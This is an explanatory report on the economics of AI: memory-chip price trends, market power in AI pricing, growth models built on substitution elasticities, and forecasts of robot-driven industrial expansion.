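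DRAM prices have kept rising since July, but more slowly. Most published figures come from the research firm TrendForce. In the table below, the first two quarters are from I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*, and the next two are from *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The forecasts up to the end of 2027 are from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), and TrendForce's central scenario for 2028 is from GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

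| Quarter | Change in DRAM prices from the quarter before |
| --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | +53% to 58% |
| Q1 2026 | more than +60% (forecast made at the time) |
| Q2 2026 | about +80% |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% |
| Q4 2026 | +10% to 15% (forecast) |
| Q1 2027 | +5% to 10% (forecast) |
| Q2 2027 | +3% to 8% (forecast) |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0% to +5% each (forecast) |
| Q1 2028 | first broad decline (forecast) |

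Before this shortage, the largest quarterly increases had been around 35%. Multiplying the figures up to the end of 2026 gives a sevenfold rise, well above JPMorgan's estimate, but the figures probably overstate what the average buyer paid. The industry's DRAM revenue rose by only 24.5% in the third quarter, according to *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. If all buyers had paid 40% more, shipments would have had to fall by 11%. Long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases in the fourth quarter, according to the same article, and similar caps may already have held down the average in the third.

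Flash memory prices have already started to fall, as TechSpot reported on 19 November in *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026). 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, reports that TrendForce expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling after that. The fall reflects both growing supply and weaker demand. Supply should grow by 25% to 30% in 2027, and Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, partly because they cannot get enough AI processors to go with the storage.

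The outlook for DRAM is less clear. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that industry sources expected supply from leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. In December, however, 第一财经 reported growing shipments as manufacturers expand. Han's sources may have meant the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts. 권 reports that Samsung expects the shortage to last until 2028 because new factories and equipment take time, though Samsung also profits if customers believe this.

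### What a shortage can tell us about the long run

Demand for memory during a build-out depends more on how fast companies add data centres than on how many they already have. A company that adds 50 data centres one year and 20 the next buys 60% less memory for new sites in the second year, although its total computing capacity has grown. Demand could therefore fall sharply without anyone using less AI. High prices also fund new memory factories, which may open just as data-centre construction slows. We would expect the price of any manufactured good to rise when demand grows faster than factories can be built, so such a rise is a poor guide to the price once supply has had time to respond.

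The memory shortage is still large enough to matter while it lasts. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that capital spending by large cloud companies would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. With 2025 spending set at 100, the total would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from 93 to 202, while spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95. The entire increase in 2027 would therefore go to memory, and much of it would pay for higher prices instead of more chips. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of 2027 memory revenue, though it still expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69%.

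Some of the price increase could remain after the shortage ends, as profit for DRAM makers. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. It also reports growing expectations that the industry's long-term margins will be higher than in earlier cycles.

### How market power keeps prices above cost

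Suppose a task takes $2 of compute and a person would do it for $40. If many companies sell equally good AI, competition pushes the price towards $2 plus whatever they need to cover training costs. A company with no rivals can charge almost $40. If its compute cost then falls to $1, its price stays the same and its profit rises by $1 per task.

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models this problem for a country that buys AI from a foreign supplier. The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee for using it at all. The firms that buy it sell differentiated products, and each sets its price at σ/(σ − 1) times its marginal cost, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between those products. If σ is 5, the multiple is 1.25, so a $1 increase in the usage fee raises the price of a product that uses one unit of AI by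 $1.25. The access fee does not change marginal cost, but it keeps some firms from entering, so customers have fewer products to choose from.

The usage fee has a ceiling because firms can hire people instead. That ceiling falls as AI spreads, because workers who lose their jobs crowd into other work and their wages drop, which makes hiring them more attractive. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges an access fee as well as the highest usage fee at which firms still adopt AI. If a regulator caps only one fee, the supplier has a reason to raise the other.

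Where AI has already taken over a task completely, a somewhat higher fee for using it may not bring the jobs back. Displaced workers then face higher prices on top of lower wages, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". In many trade models, by contrast, expensive AI would protect workers from replacement.

These results come from a model, and the damage to national welfare depends partly on its assumption that AI profits leave the country. If residents owned the supplier, high fees would still distort prices, but the profits would stay in national income. Prices for older AI abilities have fallen fast, which suggests that no company has much lasting market power over them. Such power is more likely with the newest abilities, which only one or two companies may offer for a while. Athey and Scott Morton also point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips and to the companies that control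 phone operating systems and office software, through which AI products reach their users.

### Will chips that can do human work be dear or cheap?

The evidence so far concerns AI that does some human work. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, a January 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), asks what happens to the prices of chips, electricity and remote-controlled robots once the right software lets them do everything ambitious people do, including founding companies. Two well-supported economic principles give opposite answers.

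When a population grows, people find new productive things to do, so wages hold up in the long run. If AI workers do the same, additional ones stay valuable and the chips that run them stay expensive. But when demand for a manufactured product grows, firms build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply. By that reasoning, chips become cheap, and so does any human work they can replace.

At any moment the price depends on whether new uses are found faster than new factories are built. If neither runs out, the essay argues, the economy grows at a rate far above 100% a year. Most economists also reject that, because nothing like it has ever happened. So at least one of three familiar beliefs must be wrong: that resourceful workers remain valuable however many there are, that manufactured goods get cheaper as output grows, or that economies grow by a few percent a year.

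Current trends already cast doubt on the third belief. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest about $720 billion in 2026, according to the Associated Press. If that sum grew for ten years at the 68% a year implied by Epoch AI's chip figures, it would reach about $127 trillion, roughly the world's present annual output. Either spending growth slows long before then, or the economy becomes much larger. A slowdown seems far more likely if AI can still do only part of what people do, because the tasks left to people would limit the usefulness of additional chips.

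The essay leans towards cheap chips. Based on how much calculation a human brain does, it guesses that the compute and electricity to run superhuman AI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour at the prices of the time. At October 2026 prices, $0.10 rents an H100 for about two minutes, so the guess requires either a large fall in rents or software much more efficient than the brain comparison guarantees.

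The dilemma depends on what units the price is in, a question one reader of the essay raised. Suppose a chip earns its owner $20,000 a year both before and after the economy grows tenfold. Its earnings are unchanged in dollars but have fallen by 90% as a share of the economy. The price of a chip can also rise when measured in one good and fall when measured in another. If the hourly rent of an H100 has stayed roughly level since 2023, it now buys many times more AI answers of 2023 quality, but about as much bread as it did then.

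## Growth models in which physical production limits digital abundance

The value of extra chips depends on what an economy can do with more digital output when it has no more houses, machines or nurses than before. In Baumol's model, the slow sector can always hire more people, so its output can grow. Growth models of AI instead cover the case where physical output is fixed or grows much more slowly than digital output. They start from a production function, a formula for calculating output from the quantities of inputs.

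### Two results from one formula

Let M be physical output, D digital output, and Y the final output that the two produce together, counted in average baskets of purchases. If the elasticity of substitution σ is constant, the production function is:

Y = [a · M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · D^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of physical output. Under competition, the price of each good equals what one more unit of it adds to Y. Dividing one price by the other gives the price of physical goods in digital goods:

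P = a/(1−a) · (D/M)^(1/σ)

If physical output stays fixed while digital output grows a hundredfold, P rises 10,000-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 316-fold at 0.8. The same rule links prices and quantities in Baumol's model, but there productivity sets the price and buyers choose the quantities. Here the quantities are given, and the price adjusts until people are willing to buy them.

The same formula shows how much an economy gains from unlimited digital output. Call the digital share of income s. Under competition, the physical term in the square brackets makes up a fraction 1−s of the total. When σ is below one, the exponent on D is negative, so the digital term shrinks to zero as D grows without limit. Only the physical term remains, and therefore:

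new output / old output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

The result holds for any group of tasks with income share s. Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, whose share is 2%, and to cognitive labour, whose share is a third.

| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software (2% of income) | Unlimited cognitive labour (a third) | Unlimited output of tasks with half of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
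| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 2 times |
| 0.8 | +8% | 5 times | 16 times |

At an elasticity of one or more, the gain is infinite. Jones's slides give the simple rule that an infinite amount of a task raises output by that task's share of the economy. The rule is right for small shares at an elasticity of 0.5, but at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited software would add less than 1%. Conversable Economist reports another of Jones's calculations, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives 19% at an elasticity of 0.2.

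The table shows the value of digital abundance with everything else held fixed. It leaves out new inventions and the extra physical output from displaced office workers who retrain for physical jobs, such as installing heat pumps. The models below add these responses.

Physical goods also become more expensive relative to the average basket, but only up to a limit. Suppose σ is 0.5 and physical and digital output each earn half of all income. If digital output becomes unlimited, Y doubles and the physical share of income rises from half to all. A fixed quantity of physical goods therefore buys four times as many baskets as before, even though its price in digital goods becomes infinite.

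### What happens as machines take over more tasks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, separates AI that helps make goods from AI that helps make ideas. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had combined the two in a 2019 model of automation. As Jones and Tonetti describe the model, output requires a range of complementary tasks. Machines do some and people do the rest. Neither gets better at any particular task, but the share of tasks that machines can do rises over time at a rate set outside the model.

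Automation then has two opposite effects. Suppose σ is 0.3 and machines go from doing half the tasks to three quarters. The same workers now concentrate on half as many tasks, which raises output as much as having 2.7 times as many workers would. But the same machines have to cover more tasks, which lowers output as much as losing 44% of them would. Automation alone therefore makes machines scarcer, and growth depends on building more of them.

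As long as people must do some essential task, their work on it limits output. Even if the output of tasks earning 95% of income became unlimited, total output would rise only about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, much as in Baumol's case of fixed proportions. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

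Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) added machines that improve at the tasks they already do. These improvements lower the capital share when σ is below one, because the price of the machines' output falls by more than its quantity rises. Automating more tasks raises the capital share, since income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of machines.

Automation and rising machine productivity can have offsetting effects on the capital share of income. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do 60% of the tasks, and their owners receive 36% of income. If machines come to do 70% of the tasks and nothing else changes, the capital share rises to 58%. If the machines also become 2.4 times as productive, it falls back to 36%. An economy can therefore automate for a long time with steady growth and a stable capital share while automation is still far from complete, so a stable share in the past is not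 evidence that automation was slow.

### Separate physical and intelligence sectors

Kording and Marinescu build a model in which people can move between thinking work and physical work. Physical capital and labour produce physical output, while AI capital and labour produce intelligence, which covers everything a person could do virtually. A formula like the one above combines the two, with an elasticity of 0.6. They take this number from an estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing. Applying that estimate here treats labour as an intelligence input, although factory workers also do physical work.

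With an elasticity below one, extra intelligence eventually stops adding to output, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. A perfect operator can avoid wasting any of an excavator's movements, but each scoop still holds only as much earth as the shovel does. They cite several kinds of evidence for saturation:

- Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises.
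- Research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year across the fields in one study.
- Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s.
- American workers reported in 2024 that generative AI saved time equal to 1.4% of all working hours.

This evidence is consistent with diminishing returns, but it doesn't measure how well intelligence can replace physical output. Research may be getting harder because people have already found the easy ideas, not because laboratories lack equipment. The survey covers chatbots from 2024, which could do far less than current models.

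#### How workers move and what happens to wages

People move between the intelligence and physical sectors until both pay the same wage, as in Baumol's model. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, fewer people are needed for the remaining ones, and workers move into physical jobs. This happens whenever intelligence tasks can replace one another more easily than physical output, which seems a reasonable assumption.

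Cheap intelligence raises the wage by making physical work more valuable, as when better planning lets a building crew finish more houses. But workers who move into physical jobs push the wage down, because they have to share a fixed stock of tools and machines. In the baseline, the wage is proportional to (Y/b)^(1/0.6), where Y is output and b is the share of workers in physical jobs. Suppose AI raises output by 10%. If b rises from 30% to 31.2%, wages rise by about 10%. If b rises to 36%, they fall by about 13.5%.

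Automation can lower wages in this model only if the physical share of employment grows. Kording and Marinescu cite research by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who found that occupations less exposed to AI, such as preparing and serving food, had been losing employment share because firms without AI grew more slowly. According to the model, automation should therefore have been raising average wages at that time.

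#### The simulations

The first set of simulations keeps the stocks of AI capital and physical capital constant while AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks. In the baseline, wages rise at first and then fall. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the parameters to illustrate this hump-shaped path, so it is not a forecast. When they raise the weight of physical output from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise throughout.

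The elasticity of substitution between physical and digital goods also has a large effect. At 0.5, wages end up higher than they were without automation, and at 0.9 they end up far lower. Output, by contrast, rises with the elasticity. If a video consultation can easily replace a visit to the surgery, the economy gains more from cheap AI, but the work of people who have moved into physical jobs is worth less. More physical capital helps workers in every case shown, because it gives those people more equipment to work with.

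A second set lets AI capital grow while AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years:

| AI capital doubles every | Elasticity | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.6 | rise quickly, then level off |
| 24 months | 0.6 | rise more slowly, without falling |
| 24 months | 1.33 | fall during automation, then grow without limit |

With the baseline parameters and AI doing every intelligence task, the intelligence sector receives about 54% of income. The gain formula then implies that even unlimited AI capital would raise output about 3.2-fold and wages about sevenfold. Wages rise more than output because workers receive a steady share of physical-sector income, which grows from 46% of the original output to all of the new output.

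This large gain assumes that people keep the physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu suggest that, if robots take over some of those jobs, the model's two sectors could instead represent a human domain and a machine domain. If machines could do everything, wages in the model would fall to zero. They think machines are unlikely to reach that point because complex robots are expensive and regulation may make them more so.

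The simulations also hold the stock of buildings, tools and vehicles fixed. This is a simplification over five years and would be hard to defend over twenty, because investors would have good reason to equip all the new physical workers.

### Estimating the speed of automation from the past

Jones and Tonetti use American data to estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks and how quickly machines then improve at them, without dividing the tasks into physical and digital ones.

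In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps getting better faster than the worker would have. This leads to a simple equation for productivity growth:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

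Baseline growth combines people's improvement at their tasks with growth from all other sources, such as better product quality. To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast tasks move from people to machines, which no official statistic measures.

Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do. An AI model then estimated how much of each task machines were doing at different dates, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates. For private business as a whole, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

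The rest is arithmetic:

1. At an elasticity of 0.3, moving 1.7% of human tasks to machines raises the effectiveness of labour by 1.7% × 1/(1−0.3), or about 2.4% a year.
2. The effectiveness of labour actually grew by 2.3% a year, which leaves at most −0.1% for baseline growth.
3. Total productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so the improvement of machines relative to people must account for about 1.3 points.
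4. Dividing by a capital share of 35% gives a lead for machines of at least 3.6 percentage points a year, using unrounded figures.

These limits depend on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour.

If the lead stays at 3.6 percentage points a year, tasks that people still do become about 43% more expensive over ten years relative to tasks that machines do. In the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points, the increase is about 160%. Any rise in wages relative to the cost of renting machines adds to these increases.

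Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. The capital share would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%, as Benjamin Jones and Liu's argument about better machines implies.

The estimates depend heavily on the AI tool. If the true automation rate is half the tool's estimate, the lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The lead was at least 5 points in every sector in that draft and at least 3 in the March version. The general finding that growth came from giving more tasks to machines that were improving seems plausible, but the numbers could still change a lot.

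#### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti connect automation to research. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, in laboratories as well as factories, and output grows faster. They simulate two cases, one that continues the pattern of private business since 1950 and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

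| | Historical pattern | Whole economy like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The second future starts at about twice the long-run American growth rate, so it is best read as an extreme case, as Jones and Tonetti intend. Infinite income is impossible, so the model breaks down, probably because land, energy or something else it leaves out would start to limit growth.

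Each simulation has three versions, with different assumptions about the last few tasks. In these versions, machines either eventually take over all tasks, never take over 3% of them, or get ever closer to doing all of them without finishing. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. But in the historical simulation, all three versions look the same for the next 75 years, so whether a few tasks stay human permanently matters very little this century unless automation speeds up.

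What decides whether growth explodes is a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself through ideas and automation. If Φ is above one, each round of growth brings about a larger one. They approximate it as:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

An automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% gives a Φ of about 2. In the full historical simulation, Φ is 0.95, which implies that growth eventually settles at 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9%. Small errors in Φ therefore greatly change the very long-run forecast, although the economy would take well over a century to reach these growth rates.

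Newer results, in slides Jones presented in May 2026, show slightly faster growth in the historical case and much faster growth in the fast case. A July post about the revised paper on the blog Bayesian Investor reports that growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040 and that the elasticity is now 0.2. A lower elasticity should tighten the bottlenecks, so other parameters have presumably changed too.

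### The case against slow growth

The data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, before AI agents could do long software tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that averages over several decades can't reflect what we have learned in the last few years. Jones and Tonetti's second simulation partly answers this by allowing for a break with the past. But it takes its speed from an industry whose machines were mostly built for particular jobs, and a system that can learn many jobs may spread differently.

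The essay also points out that a single stock of ideas improves all machines in the model. In reality, companies can earn more by automating a bottleneck task when its price is higher, so research should concentrate on the bottlenecks. That incentive also existed in the past. Teaching and medical care have been getting more expensive for decades, which gave inventors a strong reason to make them cheaper, and the historical data already reflect any success they had. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes such research much more likely to succeed.

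AI may do that, and the critics have a good case on this point. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy and therefore has the same bottlenecks. Some research, such as the design of better AI software, needs far less physical work than the average industry. The essay suggests modelling ideas about AI separately, so that AI can speed up its own improvement in the model. It also predicts that AI will help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments, which would change parameters that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed.

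The gain formula still applies to laboratory research. If AI could perform unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up 70% of research costs, and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, research output would rise 3.3-fold, a large but one-time increase. Sustained acceleration would require AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks, including physical experiments.

The essay also proposes adding digital workers whose number grows with investment. If these workers can do only cognitive tasks, this alone would change little, because the calculation in which unlimited cognitive labour adds 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 already covers them. They could matter far more by speeding up research or operating robots.

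Machines may also work with people on a task instead of replacing them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a computer does not make a nurse better at nursing. The essay argues that people often use AI as a partner, which could raise human productivity at the tasks that limit growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that people's productivity improves by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection rather than measurement. If AI assistance raised it to 2%, growth would eventually settle at 2% instead of 0.5%, even if some tasks always needed people.

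#### Whether the elasticity rises with time

Firms and households need time to reorganise. A company can't replace its branch offices with an app in a month, but it may over ten years. Jones and Tonetti accept a version of this point, that once firms can change which tasks they automate, capital and labour replace each other more readily than the elasticity between tasks implies. Kording and Marinescu add that technology may turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would also raise the elasticity.

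The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI may not be constant. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies automation with a fixed cost for each task, such as the cost of training a model. A firm that inspects a million parts a year has a lower fixed cost per part than one that inspects a thousand, so AI's advantage over workers depends on scale. In the paper's model, the elasticity follows from these costs and can differ between small and large markets.

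Small differences in the elasticity of substitution have large effects on output. For tasks that earn half of all income, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8 turns a doubling of output into a sixteenfold rise. The main evidence against a high value is that computing's share of income has fallen since 2000, even though firms had a quarter of a century to reorganise around cheaper computers. However, this evidence concerns older computers, which could replace far fewer activities than AI can.

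### Elasticity and the pace of physical automation

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. He attributes almost all of his disagreement with Jones to when such robots will arrive. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth requires.

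The forecast depends on the view that AI is now general enough for robot software to improve mainly with more computing and data. The blog cites demonstrations of dexterous robots and the growing length of tasks that AI can complete. The trend in task length comes from digital work, and the blog simply assumes that it carries over to physical work. Even with good software, large numbers of robots would still have to be built.

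Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes the opposite, that physical work may remain expensive to automate for a very long time. Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find easy, such as grasping an object, can require far more computation than skills they find hard, such as mathematics. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work. Labour's share of income falls from 100% to 50% after about 12 years, when AI takes over cognitive work, and to zero after about 92 years.

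The dates mean little because Bara compares a rough estimate of the whole world's compute with a workforce of only half a million, and treats a computing capacity normally given per second as an annual total. Compute also grows by just 22% a year in the example. The more useful result is that labour keeps half of all income for as long as physical work needs people, but this depends on an elasticity of exactly one. With a lower elasticity, labour's share would climb back towards 100% as cognitive output grew, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulations when some tasks always need people.

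The assumptions behind these forecasts can be set side by side:

| Model or forecast | Elasticity | Automation of physical work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kording and Marinescu, AI capital doubling every two years | 0.6 | none | wages rise, then level off |
| Kording and Marinescu, same growth of AI capital | 1.33 | none | wages fall, then grow without limit |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 0.3 | gradual, as in the past | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
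| Jones and Tonetti, like the computer industry | 0.3 | much faster | explosion before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
| Bara, numerical example | 1 | after about 92 years | labour keeps half of income until then |
| Bayesian Investor | matters little once robots arrive | human level around 2030 | at least 30% growth by 2040 |

In Kording and Marinescu's model, changing only the elasticity replaces a ceiling on wages with unlimited growth. Jones and Tonetti keep the elasticity fixed and go from 2.5% growth to explosive growth, mainly by letting machines improve faster. Assumptions about research also matter, largely because they affect how soon machines can take over the work that still needs people.

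How much slow progress in robotics hurts growth depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is well above one, cheap digital goods can replace many physical ones, and slow robotics does less harm. If it is 0.3, even unlimited thinking adds little until machines can do physical work too. Fast robotics would still leave some limits. Bayesian Investor expects weak links to remain after 2030, mostly things like energy.

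## Manufactured goods when machines build machines

Several of these models hold the stock of machines and buildings fixed, so physical output is scarce by assumption. Over a longer period, factories can build more machines and factories. Manufactured goods cost what they do largely because people do much of the work, often several steps before the final factory. If robots did all of it, the price of a car or a washing machine would depend on energy, minerals, land and the return investors want for waiting.

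### Labour in the supply chain

Suppose an appliance sells for $100, and competition leaves no profit beyond a normal return on investment. Its maker spends $15 on wages, $15 on machines, $3 on energy, $2 on land and $65 on parts and materials. Of the machine cost, $10 replaces machines that wear out and $5 goes to investors. Wages look like a small item, but the suppliers and the companies that build the machines have workers too. Tracing each payment back gives:

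| | Wages | Energy | Land and minerals | Return to investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final factory | $15 | $3 | $2 | $5 |
| Makers of parts and materials | $23 | $11 | $7 | $10 |
| Makers of the machines | $12 | $4 | $2 | $6 |
| Whole chain | $50 | $18 | $11 | $21 |

In this example, wages are 15% of the final factory's costs but half of the product's price. The figures are invented, but the wage share of the price is close to a real one. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that the capital share of American computers and electronics, counted across the whole supply chain, was about 50% and had been very stable. Chip plants may look almost empty of people, but about half of what buyers pay for electronics still goes to wages.

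Economists calculate such shares from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Hubmer's *Supplement to "The Race Between Preferences and Technology"* (2023) does this for American goods every five years from 1982 to 2012. The result involves some guesswork, because nobody knows how much of a self-employed machinist's income pays for work and how much for tools. Hubmer assumes the same split in every industry. According to Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Hubmer found that capital goods had become cheaper relative to consumption goods and that technology had made supply chains more capital-intensive.

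### Automating one stage or the whole chain

Suppose an appliance costs $100, including $50 of wages across all stages of production, $15 of which is paid at the final factory. If robots can do the final factory's work for a tenth of the wages, the $15 falls to $1.50 and the appliance costs $86.50. If robots do the same at every stage, the $50 falls to $5 and the price drops to $55. As robots become cheaper still, the price approaches $50, which covers energy, land, minerals and returns to investors.

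Cheaper machines also require less investment, so at the same interest rate the part of the price that goes to investors would fall by a few dollars more. But a rush to build factories could raise interest rates. If it doubled the return investors demanded, the fully automated appliance would cost $76 instead of $55. High required returns can therefore keep goods expensive for some time after robots have taken over the work.

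Gradual improvements add up along a chain in the same way. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) describes an economy with two industries, where one makes parts using only labour and the other turns them into a final good. If the second industry spends 40% of its budget on labour and 60% on parts, and both industries raise their productivity by 3% a year, the final good becomes about 4.8% a year cheaper relative to wages. This is the full 3% from the second industry plus 60% of the 3% from the first.

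Even at half its old price, the appliance would become dearer relative to digital goods if their prices fell faster still.

### Robots that build robots

Robots are manufactured goods too, so they can help to make more of themselves. The Forethought essay uses a simple equation for this:

growth rate of the robot stock = s × A − δ

If a robot that did nothing else could build one robot a year, and 10% of robots wore out each year, then robots that spent half their time building robots would increase their number by 40% a year, doubling it about every two years. If they spent only 10% of their time building robots, their number would stay constant, because the new robots would only replace those that wore out.

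*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives a similar threshold that depends on the number of robots. If each robot becomes more productive as the fleet grows, a fleet that is too small to replace itself can start growing on its own once it passes a critical size. People would have to build robots until the fleet reached that size.

Somebody also has to pay for the machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings finance part of today's investment, so automation that cuts wages too early can reduce the savings that fund it. They call the point at which machine owners' savings alone can finance further automation "breakaway". This financial condition is separate from the technical one. In their model, more automation can bring breakaway closer even while lowering output, if it shifts enough income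 to machine owners.

The first robots able to do general physical work would probably attract investment easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a $100,000 robot that works five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year. Each year it does $250,000 worth of work and costs perhaps $25,000 to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock, and calculates that it pays for itself in six weeks.

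Both calculations use today's wages, which robots would eventually drive down. If competition among robots halved the price of the work in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the payback period would be a year. If the price fell by 90%, the robot's earnings would cover only its running costs. A robot earns a large scarcity rent at first, but the rent shrinks as the number of robots grows.

### How long the scarcity would last

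Trammell and Korinek (2023) review growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that self-replicating machines would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research. The models do not establish how fast growth would be, so Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables for 2017. These cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. In the calculation, Binder replaced the workers with robots and computer chips and found the whole system's maximum growth rate.

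By this calculation, physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly change the result. The calculation is cautious in assuming no new technology, but it also assumes that AI can do all the necessary work. In the fastest case, almost all output goes into expanding production.

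MacAskill and Moorhouse note that power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, ignoring permits. They reason that if automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them are used for this, their number doubles about every two and a half years. They also cite fruit flies, which can double their biomass in under a week, as proof that complicated machinery can reproduce quickly. The flies show what physics allows, but they are weak evidence about factories, which need steel and other materials that are harder to obtain than a fly's food.

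Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The time needed to grow tenfold depends on the doubling time:

| Case | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binder, maximum reinvestment | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 5.5 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factory example | 2.5 years | 8.3 years |
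| Slow growth, for comparison | 25 years | 83 years |

These times leave out the start, when few robots are available to do the building. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A household that needed a new boiler in those years might pay more for it because of the robots, although they would later make boilers cheap.

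### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots are still far from doing all the work in a supply chain. On 10 November Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed them, and succeeded 96% of the time.

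The trial shows that a humanoid can do one useful job in a real factory. It provides little information about cost, because DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. It is also unclear what counts as one success. If the 96% refers to single parts and errors are independent, the robot would pick all ten parts in a set correctly only 66% of the time. If fixing a failure takes a person five times as long as doing the pick by hand, the robot saves 80% of the labour instead of 96%.

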